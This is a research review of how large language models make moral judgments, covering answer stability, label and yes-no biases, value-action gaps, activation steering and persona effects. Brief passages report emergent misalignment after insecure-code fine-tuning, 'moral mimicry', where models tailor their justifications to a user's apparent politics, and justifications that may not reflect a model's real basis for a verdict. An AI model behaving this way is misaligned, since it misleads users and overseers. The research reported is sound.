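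*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models with reasoning on and off and found higher stability. Between 1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and 9% (Qwen3.5) of verdicts on 100 scenarios changed with the mode. When Madur asked each question three times, the verdict varied on at most seven scenarios, and paraphrasing changed no more than one verdict in ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to establish a rate, and many of the scenarios were easy, with all five models agreeing on 79 of them. Claude also reasoned very little with the mode on, averaging 33 tokens against Qwen's 2,639, so its stability is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

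### Labels and the order of options

In a forced choice, a preference for one label can look like a moral preference. If "Case 1" spares the young person in 60% of a set of car dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young in 60% of them and the old in 40%. It will have an AMCE of 0.20 for youth, even though its answers don't depend on the content of the dilemmas.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found an imbalance of this sort in the scenarios of an earlier Moral Machine study by Takemoto. On a balanced set they generated, some models turned out to choose at random on several attributes. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preference, as did swapping the labels between the two outcomes. The models did well across prompts when one option was plainly better.

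Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold. Their conclusion is convincing for small preferences and for weak models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on which they ran their first tests. It is less convincing for GPT-4's near-unanimous preference for humans over pets, which a modest imbalance could not produce. The 52-model study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto also used the "Case 1" and "Case 2" format, so its near-zero AMCEs deserve caution.

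Option order matters less in newer models. *ABHBench* (2026) reports no significant effect of order in most of the models it tests. The exceptions are OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, which show significant effects in about 9% of scenarios, though a 5% threshold would produce some of these by chance. Training can also reduce order effects. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model was trained by having it argue about moral questions and score its own arguments. Reversing the options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios before this training and 6.6% after.

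But training barely changed a worse inconsistency. When the model was given each side's account of the same conflict, it sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples worked better. It then changed its answer when the options were reordered in only 2.1% of cases, and sided with both narrators in 27%. Random examples also reduced the changes due to reordering, to 4.3%, but didn't make the model less likely to side with both narrators. Giving the same answer when options are reordered therefore seems a poor sign that a model's judgement of a conflict doesn't depend on who describes it.

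### Inaction and the word "no"

A model may also contradict itself when a question is reversed. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

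Asking both whether to leave and whether to stay lets researchers separate a bias towards answering "no" from a bias towards inaction. Suppose a model answers "yes" to leaving in 20% of replies and "yes" to staying in 40%. It then favours leaving 20% of the time under the first question and 60% under the second. The 40-point gap is due to a preference for the word "no". The average, 40%, is a better estimate of how much the model favours leaving than either figure alone. If that average is consistently lower than people's wherever leaving counts as taking action, the model has a stronger bias towards inaction than people do.

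Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 were biased towards inaction and towards answering "no". According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the first of four experiments compared the models with 285 Americans on 13 dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report unethical practices. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, and only the models leaned towards "no". A second experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas gave the same result. In a third, which used everyday conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, the models showed both biases and people showed neither.

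In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained further on human responses, had neither. This suggests that the biases come from post-training, at least in Llama. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, and other companies train their models differently. Maier suggested to Dolan that having people rate a chatbot's replies can't detect such biases. That makes sense, because each "no" can look like sensible advice until someone compares the two answers.

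### Three preferences in one answer

Cheung and colleagues' result could come from a preference for the word "no", for its position on the page, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of a preference for the word. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of the letters A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

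Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the three in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several released in 2026. The study used 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. For each dilemma, let p<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model favours an action when "yes" is the answer in its favour, and p<sub>−</sub> the probability when "no" is. Then

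z = p<sub>+</sub> + p<sub>−</sub> − 1 and b = p<sub>+</sub> − p<sub>−</sub>,

where z estimates the model's position on the action and b its bias, both on a scale from −1 to 1. For the model in the roommate example, p<sub>+</sub> is 0.2 and p<sub>−</sub> is 0.6, so z is −0.2 and b is −0.4. Printing "no" before "yes" in half the prompts then shows how much of b comes from the position of the word.

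Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased, at −0.08. But when Huang used letters and other neutral labels, and balanced their order and meaning, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether it asked about approving or opposing the action. This tendency reached 0.42, the largest of its kind in the study. In the yes–no version, a preference for the word "no" may have cancelled it out. A researcher who only compared a question with its reverse would therefore have rated Luna among the least biased models.

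These biases mattered most when a model rated the two options about equally. Huang describes this with the formula

p<sub>±</sub> = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), θ is how much higher the model rates one option than the other, m is the pull of the question's form, and s is how gradually the choice follows the ratings. With m and s both at 0.2, a model that rates the options equally (θ = 0) chooses the first one 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. Any model can look unbiased on easy dilemmas.

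Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's moved 0.70 closer to zero, and all of Claude Opus 5's were small at maximum reasoning. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still had at least one measurable bias, but these biases did not all favour "no". These newer models therefore still have a yes–no problem, without the general lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in the models they tested.

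Huang's remedy is to have the model write in its own words what it would do, then have another model record the decision. In 97.5% of replies, the model chose one of the two options, and two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings (typically 0.87). The remedy works best when the question has two clear answers. Free text was much harder to sort in the study of forum posts, probably because the sorting model had to distinguish five kinds of blame in replies from models that hadn't been told to give a verdict.

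### How steady people are

People also change their moral answers when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had participants choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The sessions repeated six pairs, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the 82 participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the group, but no more than 1% of the time on three that did not.

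Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over at least three sessions and found that answers changed at average rates of 6% to 20%. People changed their answers more often when more of the patients' features favoured opposite choices. The figures were similar for trolley-style dilemmas in an experiment that Boerstler and colleagues cite, where 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying someone should and should not sacrifice some people to save others.

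Little of this change seems to come from people reconsidering their first answer. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of research on repeated dilemmas, reports that changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into a third, and that people who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their answers.

When asked the same question repeatedly, models usually answer more consistently than people. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, models departed from their usual choice in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers. The comparison with people slightly favours the models, because the human participants saw the patients in varying order and the models did not, and changing the order alone changed several of Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices. Both people and models are inconsistent mostly on the hard cases.

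The wording and order of questions affect people too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier experiments gave the different wordings to different people, which makes it hard to estimate the size of the effect. They instead tested four kinds of framing on the same people. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements of trolley problems about as much as other people's, even when the philosophers had time to reflect.

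The models' bias towards inaction is a stronger form of a human bias. Their answers also change with "yes" and "no", but Cheung and colleagues looked for the same bias in people and did not find it. People probably don't share the effects of labels such as "(A)" either. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and scrambled letters changed models' survey answers, whereas people are known to read past such errors. It is not yet clear whether changes of viewpoint and instructions affect people as they affect models, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva had no human participants. People, too, might judge a story differently after writing out their reasons.

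In a large survey, many of the day-to-day changes in people's answers cancel out. A model's preference for the last option or the word "no" biases its answers in the same direction each time, so collecting a thousand answers in one format does not remove the bias.

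## Reasons, motives and principles behind the verdicts

Two people who give the same verdict on one scenario for different reasons may give opposite verdicts on the next. Someone who blames a liar because lying is wrong will also blame a person who lies out of kindness, but someone who blames the liar for the hurt he caused may not. The same can happen between people and a model, so their agreement on one set of scenarios is weak evidence that they will agree on new ones, unless their reasons also match.

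### Suspicion of the whistleblower

In Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing study, Dr Bauer learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer does nothing or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The human answers came from an earlier study with two samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version and used a six-point scale to rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives, such as "wanted to make others look bad", and 16 character traits, such as "honest" and "loyal". Five models then answered as simulated respondents, 200 for each version and sample.

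People thought best of Dr Bauer for going to the compliance department, then the authorities, then the newspaper, and worst for staying silent. The models' average ratings followed the same order apart from a few near-ties, but their ratings of the motives were often far from people's. These are the averages for the newspaper version, with the smaller human sample:

| | Moral duty | Helping others | Own advantage | Harming others | Moral character |
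|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.90 | 5.12 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.89 | 3.04 | 2.32 | 2.63 | 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.61 | 4.79 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4o | 5.78 | 4.79 | 2.12 | 1.76 | 4.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.51 | 5.16 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 4.55 |

Gemini's character rating for someone who goes to the press is the closest to people's, but it rates that person's wish to help others 2.3 points higher than people do and their wish to harm others 1.5 points lower. A psychologist using Gemini to study why people distrust such a person would get a fairly accurate character rating but little of people's suspicion about motives.

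Across all three kinds of disclosure, people rated Dr Bauer's wish to help others about the same whether Dr Bauer spoke up or stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points). Every model rated it higher when Dr Bauer spoke up, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. The wording may explain part of this gap, because the statements don't specify who the "others" are. Some people may have thought that someone who keeps quiet about a colleague's fraud could want to help the colleague.

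Suspected hostility was also less strongly linked to character ratings in most models than in people. Among people, each extra point of suspected hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. In most models, the change ranged from a drop of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.01. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the difference in the motives themselves. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such links, and when GPT-4o's sample was cut to the size of the human samples, its difference from people was significant in only 59% of the tests.

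Despite the matching order, the models and the human participants also disagreed about the verdict. The larger human sample rated Dr Bauer only 0.19 points higher for going to the newspaper than for staying silent. For four of the five models, the gap was 1.3 to 2.3 points.

### From endorsed values to particular cases

Researchers can also ask a model which values it endorses in general and check whether its verdicts on particular cases follow from them. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*. They measured general values with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which includes an item on how relevant it is whether someone "conformed to the traditions of society" (quoted by Abdulhai and colleagues). For verdicts, they used a companion test, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describes particular acts and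 asks how wrong each one is. Someone who values authority highly in the questionnaire should judge acts of disrespect in the vignettes more harshly.

According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary from a research group at the Australian National University, answers to the questionnaire accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in people's verdicts on the vignettes, but only 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' verdicts. Within each test, the models' answers were about as coherent as people's.

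Nunes and colleagues ask whether this makes the models hypocrites, but the correlation between values and verdicts can be low without hypocrisy. Among humans, the two correlate because people differ, and those who care more about authority also judge disrespect more harshly. Repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, so a model that valued authority highly and condemned disrespect in every run would show a correlation close to zero, even though its values and verdicts matched perfectly. A fairer test compares the values within a single model to see whether the ones it endorses most are also the ones that guide its choices.

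Later studies took this approach, with mixed results. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's stated position on 56 values with the actions it chose, in scenarios set in twelve countries. The two were close for most values but clearly differed for a few, including "Independent" and "Choosing Own Goals".

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a weaker connection. Ten models and 47 Americans filled in a standard questionnaire about the ten broad values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. They then chose between actions in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts. In one, a mother asks for advice because the father of her three-year-old son plans to take the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. The options, each standing for a different value,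 are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

The correlation between how strongly respondents endorsed the ten values and how often they chose the matching actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap" that models share with people. But each correlation rests on only ten values, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.4 to 0.8 for models and −0.3 to 0.8 for people. The data are compatible with a strong link or none, and can't show whether models or people act more consistently with the values they endorse.

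The choices may also reveal less about values than intended. Proposing a meeting is sensible advice for the boy's mother whether she cares most about tradition, security or her own authority. If the options for some values tend to make better advice, respondents will choose them whichever values they endorse. This would help explain why the models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more with each other, and at 0.99 with people's average choices.

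Individual people varied far more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that range is noise, because each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000. When people saw the same question again with the options reordered, they repeated their choice only 69% of the time.

In a further test, Huang and colleagues named one of the values and asked four models to pick the option that best reflected it. The models were right 89% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues describe this as resistance to role-play. It could equally be good role-play, since a person who strongly values achievement also cares about other things and won't choose the most ambitious option every time.

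### Finding the facts that matter

Applying a principle requires noticing the facts it applies to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most test scenarios already pick out these facts, because they omit irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" and end by spelling out the choice. In one published example, a technology reviewer called Emma finds a product "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must choose between criticising it publicly, which would harm the company's reputation, and keeping silent to protect her relationship with the company.

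The researchers wrote 12 new scenarios without these aids. In one, Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. The text mentions recent rain, a passing train, barking dogs, Ethan's height and sexuality, and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, but it never uses the word "neglect". Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

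Six models and a group of lay participants answered the same questions about these scenarios and about 12 published ones. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, gave reasons, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters per experiment then compared the answers in pairs. From these comparisons the researchers estimated a score β for each source of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer source i to source j is

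P(i over j) = exp(β<sub>i</sub>) / [exp(β<sub>i</sub>) + exp(β<sub>j</sub>)].

Lay participants have a β of 0, so a model with a β of 0.33 would win 58% of its comparisons with them. Converted in this way, the results for identifying the relevant features were:

| | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
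| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

All six models did at least as well as people on the published scenarios, but none did better than people on the new ones. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. All six did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, so they had difficulty mainly with the earlier steps.

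Even the largest of these differences is modest, and their cause is uncertain. The new scenarios had more irrelevant detail and less loaded language than the old ones, and they were unpublished, so the models couldn't have been trained on them. Testing the models on the same scenarios with and without the irrelevant detail would separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The human answers had an advantage too, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario but took each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the change between them, but it does mean the models were compared with better answers than a typical participant would give.

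There is little other research to compare this with. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found only one that gave models raw information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details. The six models in Kilov's experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

A model can write its reasons before the verdict, while working out an answer, or afterwards, as an explanation. Samway and colleagues (2025) compared the two in more than 50 models, using 640 variants of the trolley problem and sorting the reasons into 16 types. According to MINT Lab's summary, reasoning before the verdict was more often deontological, concerned with duties and rights, while explanations after it appealed more to consequences.

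MINT Lab's summary concludes that the models have no stable ethical framework and fit their justifications to the task. A less damning explanation is that reasoning before a choice and explaining it afterwards serve different purposes. The reasoning can cover everything that might count, including the objection to killing anyone. The explanation is meant to justify the option chosen, and if that option saved five people instead of one, the obvious justification is the number of lives.

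Samway and colleagues also found that more capable models gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were of equal size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. The models could be holding the same principle in both cases, since even someone who always wants to save the larger group needs another reason when neither group is larger.

The text a model writes before its verdict can affect that verdict, since asking for the explanation first changed some verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. But a model may also write a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. None of the papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

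Models can also adjust their moral justifications to the political identity suggested by the prompt. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes this finding by Simmons (2023), who calls it "moral mimicry". A user who wants a second opinion may therefore get arguments for the view they already hold.

### The same principle in different cases

Some evidence suggests models apply a principle across many cases. Fränken and colleagues (2024) generated dilemmas from templates in which someone causes harm either as a means to a good end or as a side effect of pursuing it. According to MINT Lab, GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, as people do, and distinguished avoidable from unavoidable harms.

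However, the templates make the distinction easy to detect. Kilov and colleagues reprint items from an earlier version of the set. In one, a project to remove graffiti requires painting over murals "as a means to" its goal. In another, a new clinic record system upsets elderly patients "as a side effect". A model could treat the two kinds of harm differently just by responding to those phrases. A harder test would remove them and leave the model to infer the causal structure.

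Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible. MINT Lab reports that the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and long-term over short-term benefits 84% of the time, and mostly kept these preferences when told of bad consequences. But the leading models gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time when the researchers reformulated a dilemma. Most of this inconsistency presumably occurs in dilemmas where the preference is weaker.

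A model can also rank values consistently and still apply them badly. People who value honesty usually make exceptions, for instance when a lie protects someone from serious harm. A model that always chooses truth over loyalty, however bad the consequences, may be ignoring facts that should change the verdict.

### Justifications that readers accept

Other studies test how readers respond to the reasons models give. In a *moral Turing test*, people read moral judgements and guess which ones came from a machine. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a study from the University of Geneva, Google DeepMind and the École normale supérieure, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 153 people then guessed the source of the answers, earning a small payment for each correct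 guess, and indicated whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification.

Participants correctly identified whether a person or a model had written an answer 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Overall, they did not prefer the human answers. They agreed more with people on scenarios that had no moral content, and more with the models on "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case, where the respondent has to do the harm directly. They were also less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not that belief was correct.

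Readers' preference for the models on personal dilemmas was significant only for the newer model, davinci-003, which was less willing than people to sacrifice someone in them. The measure of agreement combines the verdict with the justification, so readers may have been responding to its refusals more than to its reasoning.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults compared ten pairs of passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, but participants didn't know this at first. They rated GPT-4's moral reasoning as better than people's. Once they knew that a machine was involved, about 80% of them identified its passages more than half the time, according to the British Psychological Society, possibly because those passages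 seemed better.

Both studies are good evidence that models can write moral justifications that ordinary readers find acceptable or even superior. The models are all several years old, and newer ones probably write more persuasively. But a reader who sees one justification at a time can't tell whether the model would apply the same reason to the next case. Readers of Dr Bauer's story might well have approved of the generous motives that the models attributed to the whistleblower, even though most people hadn't seen the whistleblower's motives that way.

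### Moral foundations inside the model

A more direct approach looks at the numbers inside a model, called *activations*, as it processes a text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models, seven base models and their post-trained versions. For each foundation, such as care, they recorded the activations for short scenarios about violations of care and for other scenarios, then subtracted one average from the other:

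v = mean(h<sub>care</sub>) − mean(h<sub>other</sub>),

where h is the list of activations at the last token of a scenario. The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The activations for a new text lie further along it when the text resembles the care scenarios in the ways the model registers.

The researchers tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline of everyday social norms, though far from completely. Judging by the distances the paper reports, a randomly chosen post about a foundation would lie further along its direction than a baseline post about 55% of the time in the weakest case and 70% in the strongest. Because base models already had these directions, the directions must come from the first stage of training on text. Post-training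 strengthened some and weakened others.

They then added αv to the model's activations h while it was answering, where v is the direction for a moral foundation and α sets the size of the push. A larger α raised the model's ratings of that foundation's items in a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and a negative α lowered them. This worked as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, so the directions influence the answers rather than just correlate with them.

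This weakens the claim that nothing connects a model's answers to abstract questions with its treatment of particular cases. Yu and colleagues derived the directions from vignettes about particular acts and used them to shift answers about general values. Nunes and colleagues had found results on these two kinds of test to be almost unrelated. But the two studies used different models, and a shared internal component may have little influence on ordinary answers. The experiment also didn't measure verdicts on dilemmas. A push towards "loyalty" might raise ratings on the loyalty items by making the whole topic more prominent, and it might not determine the verdict in a case where loyalty conflicts with honesty.

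### What to expect of a model's reasons

Some of these findings would count less against the models if people's reasons were no better than the models'. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have long argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Two results give this defence of the models some support. In Nunes and colleagues' study, the questionnaire left at least 62% of the variation in people's verdicts unexplained, and in Huang and colleagues' study, the link between endorsed values and choices was weak for people as well.

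The reply rebuts the claim that a model can't resemble people because it rationalises. It doesn't help researchers who use models as participants, because a simulated participant must give the reasons people give, including bad ones. People's suspicion of Dr Bauer may be unfair, but an accurate simulation would still include it.

Matching human verdicts may be the wrong test for a model that gives advice. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers in arithmetic would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Since reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would instead require a model to give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat morally similar situations alike, and make only understandable mistakes. They argue that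 a justification is valuable only if it commits the speaker to the same consideration in similar cases. People can hold a friend to a reason he gave last week, even if he thought of it after deciding.

By this standard, agreeing with most people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to do well. In the survey, 52 of the 69 papers compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, 28 tested consistency, and 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

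Someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, which reasons are adequate and which situations are alike. Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing each one with the work of experts. But in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, raters judged professional philosophers' answers no better than lay participants' answers on any of the five questions. Either the philosophers' training gave them no advantage on these scenarios, or the raters couldn't recognise it, in which case ordinary readers are also poorly placed to judge a model's reasons.

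## What changes when the model is given a persona

When a model answers in the role of different people, its answers vary because the persona changes and because the model may answer the same question differently even in one role. As with reworded questions, researchers can separate these two causes only by asking the same question several times for each persona.

### Robustness and susceptibility

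Costa and colleagues had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each model answered it ten times per persona, at a temperature of 0.1.

*Moral robustness* (R) measures how stable the ratings are within one persona. If σ<sub>pq</sub> is the standard deviation of the repeated ratings for persona p on question q, then

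R = 1/σ̄,

where σ̄ is the average of σ<sub>pq</sub> over all personas and questions. *Moral susceptibility* (S) measures how much the personas differ from each other. For each question q, let τ<sub>q</sub> be the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings. Then

S = (1/Q) Σ<sub>q</sub> τ<sub>q</sub>,

where Q is the number of questions. Here is an invented example with three personas, two questions and three repetitions:

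| | Authority: ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Harm: ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Army officer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Student | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The six standard deviations average 2/6 = 0.33, so R is 3. The persona means for authority are 3, 5 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 1.63. Those for harm are 5, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 0.47. S is therefore (1.63 + 0.47)/2 = 1.05. (As in the paper, the calculation divides by n − 1 for repeated ratings and by the number of personas for persona means.)

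Among the 15 real models, R ran from 3.3 to 108, but S only from 0.66 to 1.04:

| | R | Average standard deviation of repeated ratings (1/R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (2 models) | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2 models) | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (5 models) | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama 4 (2 models) | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
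| Grok 4 (2 models) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

If nine of ten ratings agree and the other is one point off, their standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average standard deviation of 0.31 is about what you would get if almost every set of ten ratings had one rating that was a point off. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 0.009 is what you would get if about three sets in a hundred did.

An S of 0.75 means that a persona's mean rating typically lies about three quarters of a point from the average across personas. Some personas had a much larger effect. Averaged over all models, the score for authority was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another.

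Across the models, R and S were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03). The Claude models gave very steady answers within a persona but had a middling S, so ignoring the persona doesn't explain their steadiness.

Personas also affected answers on some moral topics more than others. In the published values, S was higher on average for loyalty, authority and purity than for either harm or fairness in 14 of the 15 models. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, had an S of 0.52 for harm, 0.43 for fairness and about 1.0 for the other three. This may be partly because harm and fairness scores had little room to rise, since the models already averaged 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5 without a persona.

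### Post-training, pre-training and temperature

Costa and colleagues infer that R depends mainly on post-training and S mainly on pre-training, the initial training on a vast amount of text. The company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation in R (on a logarithmic scale), while the model's size made no systematic difference. S varied little and had no significant link to the company, as one would expect if S came from pre-training, since all companies train their models on similar text.

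This evidence is indirect. Models from one company share much of their pre-training as well as their post-training, so a strong resemblance within a family doesn't show which of the two produced it. The company also accounted for 54% of the variation in S, but chance alone would give about 36% with 15 models in six families. The result therefore doesn't establish a family effect, though 15 models are too few to rule one out.

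The contrast between the two ranges also depends on the choice of measure. R is a reciprocal, so it becomes very large when the standard deviation is close to zero. In points on the rating scale, the models' average standard deviations differ by at most 0.30 and their susceptibilities by at most 0.38. The most robust model is 33 times as robust as the least, but both have average standard deviations of less than a third of a point.

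Costa and Vicente (2026), two members of the same team, tested the effect of further training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one version of each model on code with security holes and another on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to cause *emergent misalignment*, where narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. All versions then answered the questionnaire as the same 100 personas.

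Robustness fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code. Even harmless training can therefore make a model's answers much less stable, which supports the idea that robustness depends on post-training. But susceptibility also rose by 37% to 112% after training on insecure code, and the average rise of 70% is larger than the gap between the least and most susceptible of the original 15 models.

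The claim that pre-training determines S is therefore too strong. A weaker version may still hold, because harmless training often had little effect on S. After training on good medical advice, S fell by 2% in one Qwen model and 13% in another. On the BFI-44 personality test, GPT-4o's S rose by 1% after training on secure code and by 88% after training on insecure code. However, ordinary post-training may also matter, since Ziaei found that the spread of Llama 3.1's simulated survey answers fell by half after the first stage.

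After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Personas that had differed by a point or two could end up at opposite ends of the scale, so a higher S did not mean that the models had become better at playing different people. The personas' answers also became erratic. In 109 of GPT-4o's 3,000 combinations of persona and question, the ten ratings spanned at least four points, which had never happened before the training. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these changes, because GPT-4o still followed the answer format perfectly in a simple lookup task and its score on a knowledge test did not detectably fall.

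Costa and colleagues conjecture that Claude is highly robust because Anthropic trains it with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. They suggest that this gives the model practice in reasoning as people with other values would. But high robustness does not require this skill, because a model only has to put nearly all its probability on one digit, even if that digit is wrong for the persona.

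Temperature affects R far more than S. For the model in the first section whose ratings varied between 2 and 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 cuts the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.13, while the mean only moves from 2.4 to 2.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the standard deviations also approach zero and R grows without limit, while each persona's mean settles on its most likely rating.

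An R of 108 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Costa and colleagues calculated R for the five GPT models from token probabilities at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and the models' ranking did not change. This check covered only one company's models, so the gap between Claude and Grok might be quite different at a temperature of 1.

### Political personas in the Moral Machine

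Neither R nor S compares models with people, and it would be hard to recruit enough people who fit a persona as narrow as a guide to Himalayan flora. Personas defined by age, gender or politics are easier to compare with people, because surveys record these details about their participants. An early attempt, *Towards "Differential AI Psychology" and in-context Value-driven Statement Alignment* (2024), had models answer a moral foundations questionnaire repeatedly as people with different politics, and found that their answers did not closely match those of real survey participants.

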